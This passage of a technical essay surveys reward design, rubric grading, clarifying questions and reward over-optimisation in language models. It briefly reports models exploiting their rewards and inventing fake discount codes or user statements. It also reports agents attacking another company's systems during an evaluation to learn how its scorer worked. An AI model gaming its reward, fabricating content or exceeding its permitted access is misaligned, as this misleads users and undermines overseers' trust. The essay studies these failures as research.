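The gains from rubric training can be modest. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run on 402 prompts, with 80 per cent used for training and the rest for validation. The prompts had an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, selected by experts. Gemini 3 Flash provided the reward, which cost about $12 in total.

The average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 after it. If all criteria count equally, that is about one more criterion met in every three or four answers. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the answers became a third shorter. But the experimenters used the validation prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the true improvement is probably smaller. On the training prompts, the score peaked in the third of five passes through the data and then declined.

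The principles themselves can make a bigger difference. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) had GPT-4o write principles for judging pairs of answers and kept only those that had led to the right verdict. Principles that the graders wrote for themselves barely helped. On difficult chat comparisons, one grader was 68.0 per cent accurate with the filtered principles and 64.0 per cent accurate with its own. Filtering requires knowing the right verdicts in advance, so this method can't provide principles for a new problem. The result does show that a grader can apply good principles that it would not have written.

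### A stated reward as evidence

A company can write good principles and still not foresee all the answers they will be used to judge. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the robot on ground that has only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that works well there. When the robot is put to use, it comes across lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it exactly drives straight through.

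*Inverse reward design* treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Let θ be Alice's true reward parameter, θ̃ the one she writes down, M the training ground and τ the robot's path. The probability that she writes θ̃ is

P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β·E[R(τ; θ)])

where the average is over the paths the robot would take in M if it followed θ̃. This is a Boltzmann choice among all the rewards she could have written, and the robot inverts it with Bayes' rule:

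P(θ | θ̃, M) ∝ P(θ̃ | θ, M)·P(θ)

Suppose Alice can write one of two rewards. One penalises grass, so the robot takes a dirt path, and the other ignores it, so the robot cuts across the grass. If she minds about the grass, the dirt path is worth 3 more to her than the shortcut. If she doesn't, it is worth 2 less, because it is longer. With β = 1, she writes the penalty with probability e³/(e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95 if she minds and 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that starts from even odds and receives the penalty becomes 89 per cent sure that she minds.

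The same calculation gives a different result for lava. The training ground has no lava, so the robot will cross none there whatever Alice writes. Her opinion of lava doesn't affect which reward she chooses, so the robot's belief about it does not change.

Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10, the mean is 0, so a robot that maximises the mean reward will take any short cut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from its belief and plan for the worst of them, which makes it go round the lava. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

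The researchers tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. The problem was much harder when software first sorted each patch into dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target. The researchers supplied the stated rewards themselves and left tests with human designers to later work.

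They also found a useful approximation in which the robot works out how it would behave on the training ground under the stated reward, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. On this view, a written reward is evidence only about which behaviour is good in the situations its author considered. A sentence that is as informative as 15 comparisons on familiar routes may therefore give no information about a route the traveller never thought about.

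An author can provide more evidence about the intended reward by writing more than one version. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment instead of one that must work everywhere. The robot treats these as independent evidence of a single true reward and multiplies their probabilities. A traveller could write "lowest fare" for short trips and "fewest changes" for long ones, and let the assistant infer how she weighs money against time.

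### Grading answers nobody foresaw

In rubric training, the candidate answers shown to the rubric's author correspond to Alice's training ground. Suppose the candidate answers about the airport were all plain travel advice, but later in training the model starts adding a discount code it made up. The rubric has no criterion for invented codes, so the formula gives them a weight of zero, and the answer still scores 0.9.

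The author would have written the same four criteria whatever she thought of invented codes, since none of the answers she saw contained one. A grader using inverse reward design would therefore not infer that she gives such codes zero weight. It would keep its prior belief about them and either mark the answer down or refer it to her.

A grader that planned for the worst case would also be too cautious, as the robot was. Suppose another answer warns of a strike on the day of the trip. No candidate answer mentioned a strike either, so the grader would penalise a warning the traveller badly needs. A language model has an advantage over the robot because it starts with a prior that travellers welcome strike warnings and dislike codes that don't work, so it could score both answers sensibly without assuming the worst.

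But a grader may have no way to apply knowledge that the criteria don't call for. In the grading instructions of *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader copies each criterion word for word, gives a reason in one or two sentences and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. When a program can check a criterion, the grader only extracts the relevant value and passes it to the program. This keeps the scores consistent, but the grader has nowhere to record a problem that the rubric's author missed.

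An advantage of literal grading is that people can predict it. If a grader may add unwritten criteria, someone reading the rubric no longer knows what the model is learning to do. A compromise would be to have the grader score only the written criteria and separately report anything important that the rubric doesn't cover. The rubric's author could then add a criterion, as Alice could add a penalty after hearing about the lava.

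### What the developers write about intent

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both companies tell their models to look beyond the literal request. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including material that helps it understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are the closest of these to a reward. Anthropic also gives reasons for its principles because it thinks this makes Claude more likely to develop good values. It concedes that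 Claude may not always live up to the principles.

OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its *Model Spec*, was meant for the researchers and annotators who produce data for RLHF, so the text still affected the reward only through the data those people produced. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the text as a target that the company trains towards and tests against. OpenAI mentions deliberative alignment as one helpful technique, but says that no single method teaches all of the Spec, which leaves out the training recipe. It also warns of the same problem Alice has, that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

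OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what a person "really" wants, which replaces her judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her later opinion as a decision she has already made.

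The same passage extends this approach to OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec itself. OpenAI therefore asks the model to interpret the Spec roughly as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot interprets a stated reward, but gives no formula for how far to depart from the literal wording.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the new examples, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model can use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her this assumption and lets her correct it. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, reasoning that a user's feedback and context show what she prefers.

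Some limits hold whatever the model infers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service waives it only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to tell her that it failed and ask whether she will pay. A user who says she is a committed Democrat still gets both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless she explicitly asks for a partisan account.

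It is unclear how OpenAI will train models to do all this. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says its current models don't fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods. Grading a model against a fixed checklist would be a poor way to teach it when to go beyond the checklist.

### How far the readings differ

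OpenAI's tests of its Model Spec show how hard it is to get a grader to read a text as its writers meant it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) collected 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec and the conversation. Guo and Wolfe found that it was more accurate when it also had a short rubric for each prompt, although the Spec and the conversation should in theory be enough. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. The rubric explains that only a single haiku complies.

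To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the grader's verdicts. Disagreements came from errors in the rubric, the grader's interpretation or the human label.

In the main test, the grader scored each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if the median was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. That may be a coincidence, but a model could easily interpret an ambiguous clause the same way when grading as when answering. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up.

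Ambiguous clauses are common. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade off one principle against another, such as helpfulness against safety limits. They found thousands of cases in which AI companies' specifications contradicted themselves or allowed more than one interpretation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also prioritized the principles differently. A better grader can't fix a contradiction in the text, so the people who wrote the specification have to decide what they meant.

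When a language model writes the rubric, its criteria can differ from those a person would have chosen. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three language models with a version that people had revised, using 200 training examples. The human version was generally stricter, which suggests that the models' criteria were too permissive or too vague. GPT-5.1 came closest, with an average weighted difference of 0.115 from the human version. This is about the same as the difference among five rubrics it wrote independently for the same material, which was 0.120 on a similar measure. The difference from the human version may be understated, because people who start from an existing rubric may leave much of it unchanged.

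The choice of grader also affects what the trained model learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific rubrics with five different graders, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the graders' scores did no better than using the best grader alone. Their method gives more weight to confident graders and leaves out answers on which the graders strongly disagree. It beat each grader used alone on both a health test and a science test. However, it can't detect a missing criterion, because five graders with the same incomplete rubric may all agree.

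*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the gap with two graders. After rubric training, a model's answers covered more of the rubric but did worse on criteria from physicians, partly because the model had learned to exploit its reward. With a grader from the same family as the one used in training, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 8.2. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, coverage rose by only 5.5 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1.

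## Questions from the AI and reports of what it has learned

A rubric applies to everyone who sends the same prompt, so the AI can't tell from it whether a particular traveller wants a short or long answer. The AI can ask her, but this takes some of her time and patience. She may also infer from the question that the AI doesn't already know what she wants, because people assume this about anyone who asks.

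### When a question is worth asking

Suppose again that 60 per cent of users want short answers and 40 per cent want long ones, and that the AI gets a reward of 1 for giving a user the length she wants. An AI that always answers briefly gets an average reward of 0.6. An AI that asks first gives everyone the right length, but its reward falls by c to account for each user's time and annoyance, leaving 1 − c. Asking is better when c is below 0.4, which is the value of knowing the user's preference.

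This leaves the 60 per cent who would have got a short answer anyway worse off by c, and the other 40 per cent better off by 1 − c.

The threshold is lower if users can easily correct a wrong guess. Let d be the reward lost when a user has to read a short answer and then ask for a longer one. Answering briefly earns 1 − 0.4d on average, so asking first is better only when c is below 0.4d. If d is 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.2. A wrong flight is much harder to correct than a wrong paragraph, so a booking assistant should ask more readily than a chatbot.

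The threshold also drops if users don't answer reliably. If what a user says matches what she wants 80 per cent of the time, following her answer satisfies 80 per cent of users, and the question is worth 0.2. At 60 per cent reliability it is worth nothing. If a user then says "long", the odds that she wants a long answer are only even, so the AI may as well have answered briefly without asking.

### Choosing which question to ask

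An AI that can ask only a few questions usually picks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to users the AI has never met. In the paper's example, someone asks for the best way to treat lower back pain without saying whether they want clinical detail, as a physical therapist would, or plain advice, as a patient would.

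Let z be the type of user, v her answer to a question and H(z) = −Σ P(z)·log₂ P(z) the AI's uncertainty about z in bits. The expected reduction from a question is

H(z) − E_v[H(z | v)]

where the average is over the answers the AI expects to hear.

Say that 20 per cent of the people who ask about back pain are professionals, so H(z) is 0.72 bits. The AI could ask whether the user wants anatomical terms, to which 90 per cent of professionals and 10 per cent of patients would say yes. A yes raises the probability that the user is a professional to 69 per cent, and a no lowers it to 3 per cent. On average, the answer leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty, half the original amount. The AI could instead ask whether she likes bullet points, to which half of each group would say yes. The answer would reveal nothing about z, and therefore nothing about her other preferences. But an AI that always asked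 about whatever it was least sure of would choose this question, because its answer is harder to predict.

Bose and colleagues developed CAPE, which first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then updates its belief about a new user after each answer and predicts all of that user's preferences, including those it never asked about. They tested it on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems, with a limit of five questions and simulated users who each cared about two to four things. CAPE's final answers matched the users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. CAPE's belief model had about 12,000 parameters, while the language model had 8 billion.

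Most of CAPE's advantage came from the learned correlations. Adapting the questions to earlier answers saved only about one question per conversation. The correlations came from profiles in a benchmark whose users were invented by language models, and real physical therapists may be less predictable than invented ones. When the simulated users were more talkative, the trained language model learned to cheat by making up things they had supposedly said earlier, which the simulator accepted.

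Other systems use the same principle with different targets. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much the answers should reveal about the user's responses to the specific items it must later predict, and can stop early once it has learned enough. *BED-LLM* (2025) tries to infer a paragraph describing someone's taste in films, so the possibilities can't all be listed in advance. Over five questions to each of 200 simulated users, its film recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a model that chose its questions freely.

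Information gain, measured in bits, is only a proxy for reward. The question that was worth nothing at 60 per cent reliability would still have reduced the AI's uncertainty by about 0.03 bits. Information gain is most useful when the AI will need to know many preferences later but can't yet tell which ones.

### Why preference training discourages questions

Language models often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this happens because of how companies collect preferences. Annotators rank candidates for the next reply in a conversation. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full and confident answer, and the annotators never see how the model would have used their answer to the question.

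Showing annotators the rest of the conversation would not be enough by itself. Suppose they can foresee the outcome perfectly, and asking a question reduces the conversation's value by 0.1. The 60 per cent who want short answers would rather get a short answer than be asked a question that wastes their time, while the other 40 per cent prefer the question. The short answer therefore wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, although asking is worth 0.9 on average and answering briefly is worth 0.6. After fine-tuning with β = 0.1, a model that used to ask half the time would ask in about one in 60 conversations. As with the Pell Grant, the comparisons don't record that some people have much more at stake than others.

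Zhang and colleagues avoid this by changing how training scores replies. For each ambiguous question, they simulate several users, each with a different answer in mind. If the model asks for clarification, each simulated user replies and the model answers them. Candidate replies are then ranked by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and a tie goes to the direct answer. In the example, asking would score 100 per cent and answering briefly 60 per cent, so asking would rank higher.

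They trained three small models this way on factual questions that people had typed into Google, and tested them on 1,960 more. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
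| The same, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then trained on the outcome of the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes beat the ordinary reward model by 4 to 6 points with all three models. But asking for clarification also raised scores on questions with only one answer, from 31.2 to 42.9 for Llama 3. GPT-4, which simulated the user, had been given the answer it was supposed to be looking for. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints may have remained, and a real person asking a factual question could not give such hints.

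Models that could choose whether to ask lost much of the benefit of asking. Llama 2's choices agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, barely more than the 52.1 per cent for random choices. It was better at recognising when it could already answer correctly.

### Training on whole conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. Before scoring a reply, they simulate how the conversation might continue, with a language model playing a user who has a goal g. The reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

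success at g − min(λ × length, 1) + a judge's rating of engagement

where the length is the amount of text in the conversation and λ sets the penalty for it. In most of the work they simulated two turns ahead.

In one example from the CollabLLM paper, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately and, without checking, also made it convert the text to lower case and drop common words. CollabLLM first asked about the user's requirements. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the original model's code. Taking later turns into account reversed the ranking, because only the question led to a correct program.

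CollabLLM was trained from Llama-3.1-8B. It solved 13.0 per cent of simulated coding tasks and 16.5 per cent of hard maths problems, compared with 11.0 and 12.5 per cent for the original model with a prompt encouraging questions. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the unprompted original, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. People took longest with the prompted model, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had the same fault to a lesser degree. On a separate test it asked for clarification of 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, but also of 28 per cent of clear ones.

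Later work has examined the simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant against different simulators, then had 283 people compare the results side by side in writing tasks. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, the trained assistant won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. It won 58.1 per cent when that language model had first been fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. A model playing a user tends to be cooperative and clear, so the assistant never practises with people who ramble or change their minds. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) addresses the same weakness without changing the simulated user, by degrading its messages before the assistant receives them.

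These results are hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which also used a language model to simulate the user and whose benefits did carry over to people. They also don't fit *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). That study starts from a detailed description of a photograph, hides between 1 and 15 of its details and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that it recovers.

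This reward comes only at the end, but it still credits each question with what it contributed. A question's value is how much its answer raises the best result the assistant can expect. Over a whole conversation, these increases add up to the final result minus what the assistant could have achieved without asking. An early question therefore gets credit even if it only made a better question possible.

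Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent when it could ask one question per detail. Training made no real difference when the assistant could ask nothing (14.8 per cent before, 13.6 after), so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When the trained assistant could decide for itself when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less.

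Then 76 people tried to recreate photographs, using the trained assistant in half their rounds and the untrained one in the other half. They could stop answering whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Seconds taken | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

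People answered fewer questions but wrote more in reply to each. Some of the time saved was probably waiting time, because the trained assistant generated only half as much text, most of it reasoning that the user never saw. The images were closer to the originals, but only slightly, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The simulated user in this study had an easier task than the one in Suh and colleagues' experiment. It only had to look up a fact in a description, whereas theirs had to respond to drafts as a person would. That may be why training against it worked. The human participants also had an easy task because they could look at the photograph at any time, but a traveller who has never thought about layovers has nothing similar to consult.

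A model that asks better questions must still use the replies. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies the model's answer after a clarification as the remaining bottleneck.

### Do models find out what users leave unsaid?

Research on language models that ask people about their preferences largely starts from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). It introduced GATE, a framework in which a language model asks a person open questions and infers her preferences from her written answers. Earlier methods had people label examples or write a prompt describing what they wanted. GATE was sometimes more accurate than these methods and took less effort. It relied on simple prompting, and the paper proposed adding an explicit measure of uncertainty, which CAPE and *BED-LLM* later did.

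Tests from 2025 give a mixed picture. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover hidden preferences in conversation, with large differences between its three tasks. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, were more pessimistic. They gave 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic problems from ten existing tests, together with simulated users who had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance they wanted. Each model answered in three conditions: without knowing anything about the user, after a conversation in which it could ask up to five questions, and with the full list of preferences in front of it. The score is

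100 × (after asking − generic) / (with the full list − generic)

so 100 means that asking was as good as being told everything, and 0 means that it made no difference. If the generic answer rates 3.0, the fully informed one 4.0 and the one after asking 2.8, the score is −20.

Of the 210 combinations of model and test, 61 (29 per cent) scored below zero, meaning that the personalised answer suited the user less well than the generic one. The best score was 40.3.

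Extra information can't make an ideal decision-maker's answers worse, because it could always ignore the information and give the generic answer. The models must therefore have misread the replies, applied them too widely or lost track of the conversation. Li and colleagues suggest that the models changed parts of the answer that had been fine. The models also asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and models that asked more questions generally did better. But when Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions, asking more improved results on social problems and worsened them on maths and science.

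The models solved 65.2 per cent of problems correctly when they gave generic answers, but only 61.8 per cent when they were given the full list of preferences and 60.1 per cent when they asked about them.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the users were simulated. Newer models may well do better, but one later test suggests that the difficulty persisted in the next generation. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could infer preferences from hints in past conversations, without asking any questions, and versions of GPT-5 were right only 40 to 55 per cent of the time. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower when a preference had changed or ran against the stereotype for that kind of person. A model that assumes each user likes what most people like will do well on average but fail users with unusual preferences.

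### What a question tells the person

When an AI asks a person a question, the answer teaches the AI about the person, and the question tells the person about the AI. If an assistant asks a traveller to choose between two flights that cost the same and differ only in their layovers, she can infer that it is unsure about her preferences on layovers and probably sure about her preferences on price. If the flights differ in price, carrier, layover and departure time, her choice might teach the assistant just as much, but she can't tell what it was trying to find out.

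In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot chooses questions by weighing how much the answer would teach it against how much the question would reveal to the person about what it has learned. It estimates the latter with a model of what a person would conclude about its knowledge from each question. Robots that considered only their own learning asked questions that users found random and misleading. Robots that considered only what the questions revealed learned as slowly as robots that asked at random. Robots that balanced the two learned as fast as the first group, and users could tell which parts of the task the robots were still unsure about and when the robots were ready to use.

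Users of such a robot also draw conclusions from what it doesn't ask. A traveller whose assistant never asks about overnight flights may assume that it knows she hates them, when it has never considered whether she does. The method reveals only the uncertainty that the robot represents, so it can't show users what is missing from the list of things the robot considers.

### Showing the reward through examples

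An AI can also demonstrate what it has learned. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), the robot chooses examples of its own behaviour that let a person infer its reward function. This is the assistance game's teaching problem with the robot as the teacher and, as before, the most useful examples are not the most typical ones.

Suppose an assistant has concluded that saving an hour of travel is worth £20 to a traveller, and she wants to know what figure it has reached. She thinks it could be £10, £20 or £50. She learns nothing from watching the assistant pay £5 to save an hour, however many times it does so, because it would do that with any of the three figures. Watching it pay £15 rules out £10, and watching it refuse to pay £30 rules out £50, so these two choices together show her that the figure is £20.

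The choice of examples depends on how the person draws conclusions from them. A perfectly logical observer needs to see each example only once, but a real person may forget the first by the time she sees the second, or take two close decisions as a sign that the assistant is generally indecisive. Milli and Dragan found that real teachers depart from the standard model of teaching, and there is no reason to expect learners to follow a standard model of learning more closely.

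### Testing the AI

If the person can pick the situations herself, she can use the examples to test the agent. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) looks for a "driver's test" that determines, with as few queries as possible, whether an agent's behaviour fits a person's values. It considers both people who can state their reward function and people whose values are only implicit. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of queries is enough to verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

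The flight example shows how a short test can cover many decisions. The traveller asks the assistant whether it would pay £15 to save an hour, and whether it would pay £30. If it says yes to the first and no to the second, the most it would pay is between £15 and £30. She would pay up to £20 herself. The assistant can then make a mistake only on flights where saving an hour costs between £15 and £30, and its worst mistake would be to pay £30 for an hour she values at £20. The two questions therefore limit the loss to £10 per hour saved on every flight, because the assistant applies the same figure to all of them.

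The guarantee depends on that last assumption. If the assistant also cares about something the test never varied, such as the commission it earns, two correct answers would not reveal this. A language model may also have no single reward function behind its choices. It could value an hour at £20 when asked about flights and at £60 when asked the same question about trains. Any test of behaviour also assumes that the AI will behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

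### Summaries the user can correct

An AI could show users what it has learned so that they don't have to infer it. For example, an assistant might show a traveller the lines "prefers cheap flights", "avoids layovers" and "likes to arrive before noon", and let her change any that are wrong. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines ask for something similar on a small scale for the user comparing job offers. Such a list would be especially useful to people with unusual preferences, which models most often get wrong.

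Editing the list helps only if the AI acts on it. In CAPE, a separate language model receives the predicted profile and writes the answer from it, so the next answer uses any correction to the profile. An ordinary fine-tuned model has no such profile. If a user asks it to describe her preferences, it writes a plausible description that may have little to do with how it chooses its answers.

A list in plain words also leaves out the trade-offs. "Prefers cheap flights" and "avoids layovers" are both true of a traveller who would pay £20 to avoid a layover and of one who would pay £200, so either could approve every line and still get the wrong flight. Users also can't correct a line that isn't there. CAPE's users would have to check ten guesses for every five questions they had answered. Some people will approve a reasonable-looking guess about something they have never considered, and the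 assistant will then treat it as confirmed.

### Explaining the reward model

A user's profile is short enough to read, but a reward model gives its scores without reasons. One way to find the reasons is to change the answer and see what happens to the score. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of the advice on getting from the airport into London:

| | Gives the fare | Leaves out the fare |
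|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Long | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Adding the fare is worth 0.5 at either length, and being short is worth 0.4 with or without the fare. Someone who saw only the short answer with the fare and the long one without it would know that the first was 0.9 better, but not how much of the difference came from the fare and how much from the length.

It is hard to change only one thing. A longer version of an answer usually contains more facts or more padding, and the score may change because of those rather than the length. The method also tests only the changes that somebody thinks of making. For example, nobody will learn that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with discount codes unless somebody tries adding an invented one.

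Some graders, such as *RewardAnything*, produce explanations with their scores. These are much easier to read than a table of altered answers, but they may not give the real reasons for the score. A person can check an explanation by editing the answer. For example, if the explanation is that points were taken off for a missing fare, adding the fare should raise the score. If the score doesn't change, the explanation was wrong.

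Even a correct explanation of a reward model does not describe the language model trained on it. Murthy and colleagues found that two models still balanced honesty and kindness differently after training on the same feedback. Someone who understood the reward perfectly would have had to examine each model's choices to learn how it balanced the two.

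## How optimising a learned reward distorts the messages

A reward model fitted to people's choices always contains some mistakes. Fine-tuning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those the reward model wrongly scores highly. If training continues long enough, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three answers, adapted here to the question about getting into London. Before fine-tuning, a language model gives a clear answer 49 per cent of the time, a vague answer 49 per cent of the time, and an answer with an invented discount code 2 per cent of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores each answer at 0.6 times its true value, but adds 0.4 for a discount code, because annotators liked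 the few codes they saw and didn't check them. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

This reward model looks reliable at first, since it correctly ranks the clear answer above the vague one, and those two make up 98 per cent of what the language model writes. The formula for the fine-tuned policy gives these results as the KL penalty β gets weaker:

| | Answers with an invented code | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
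|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with clear ones, which is a real improvement. Once few vague answers are left, the model can raise the learned reward further only by inventing more codes.

### The shape of the curve

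Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They also used this model to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

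Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. When the model wrote n answers and the learned reward picked the best, the gain in gold reward was

d(a − b·d)

When they used reinforcement learning, it was

d(a − b·log d)

In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

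They discuss several kinds of error, two of which explain most of the curve. One is random noise in the scores. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of any increase in the learned reward is real, so the true reward rises more slowly but doesn't fall. The other is error on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which probably causes the fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model will then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

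Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A stronger KL penalty didn't change the gold reward at a given distance from the original model, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true reward. Written criteria don't prevent it either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate health test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2 per cent. Its test score then fell, while its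 score from the training grader kept rising to 72 per cent. With science rubrics, the score on the separate test fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

In these experiments the policy finds flaws in the reward by trial and error, but an agent can also look for the scoring rule. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that attacked another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly motivated to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. One interpretation is that they were seeking a reward that nobody had described to them.

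### How much optimisation the feedback can support

A company can't see the true reward, so it needs another way to decide when to stop optimising. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the stopping point to the number of comparisons. They assume the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N random answers then has a reward about σ√(2·log N) above the average.

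Two things limit N. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the original can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers. And M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they provide no information about any others. The gain is therefore at most about

σ√(2·min(K, log(pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The company should let K grow in line with log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the KL divergence that they can support. If M rises from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises by just 40 per cent.

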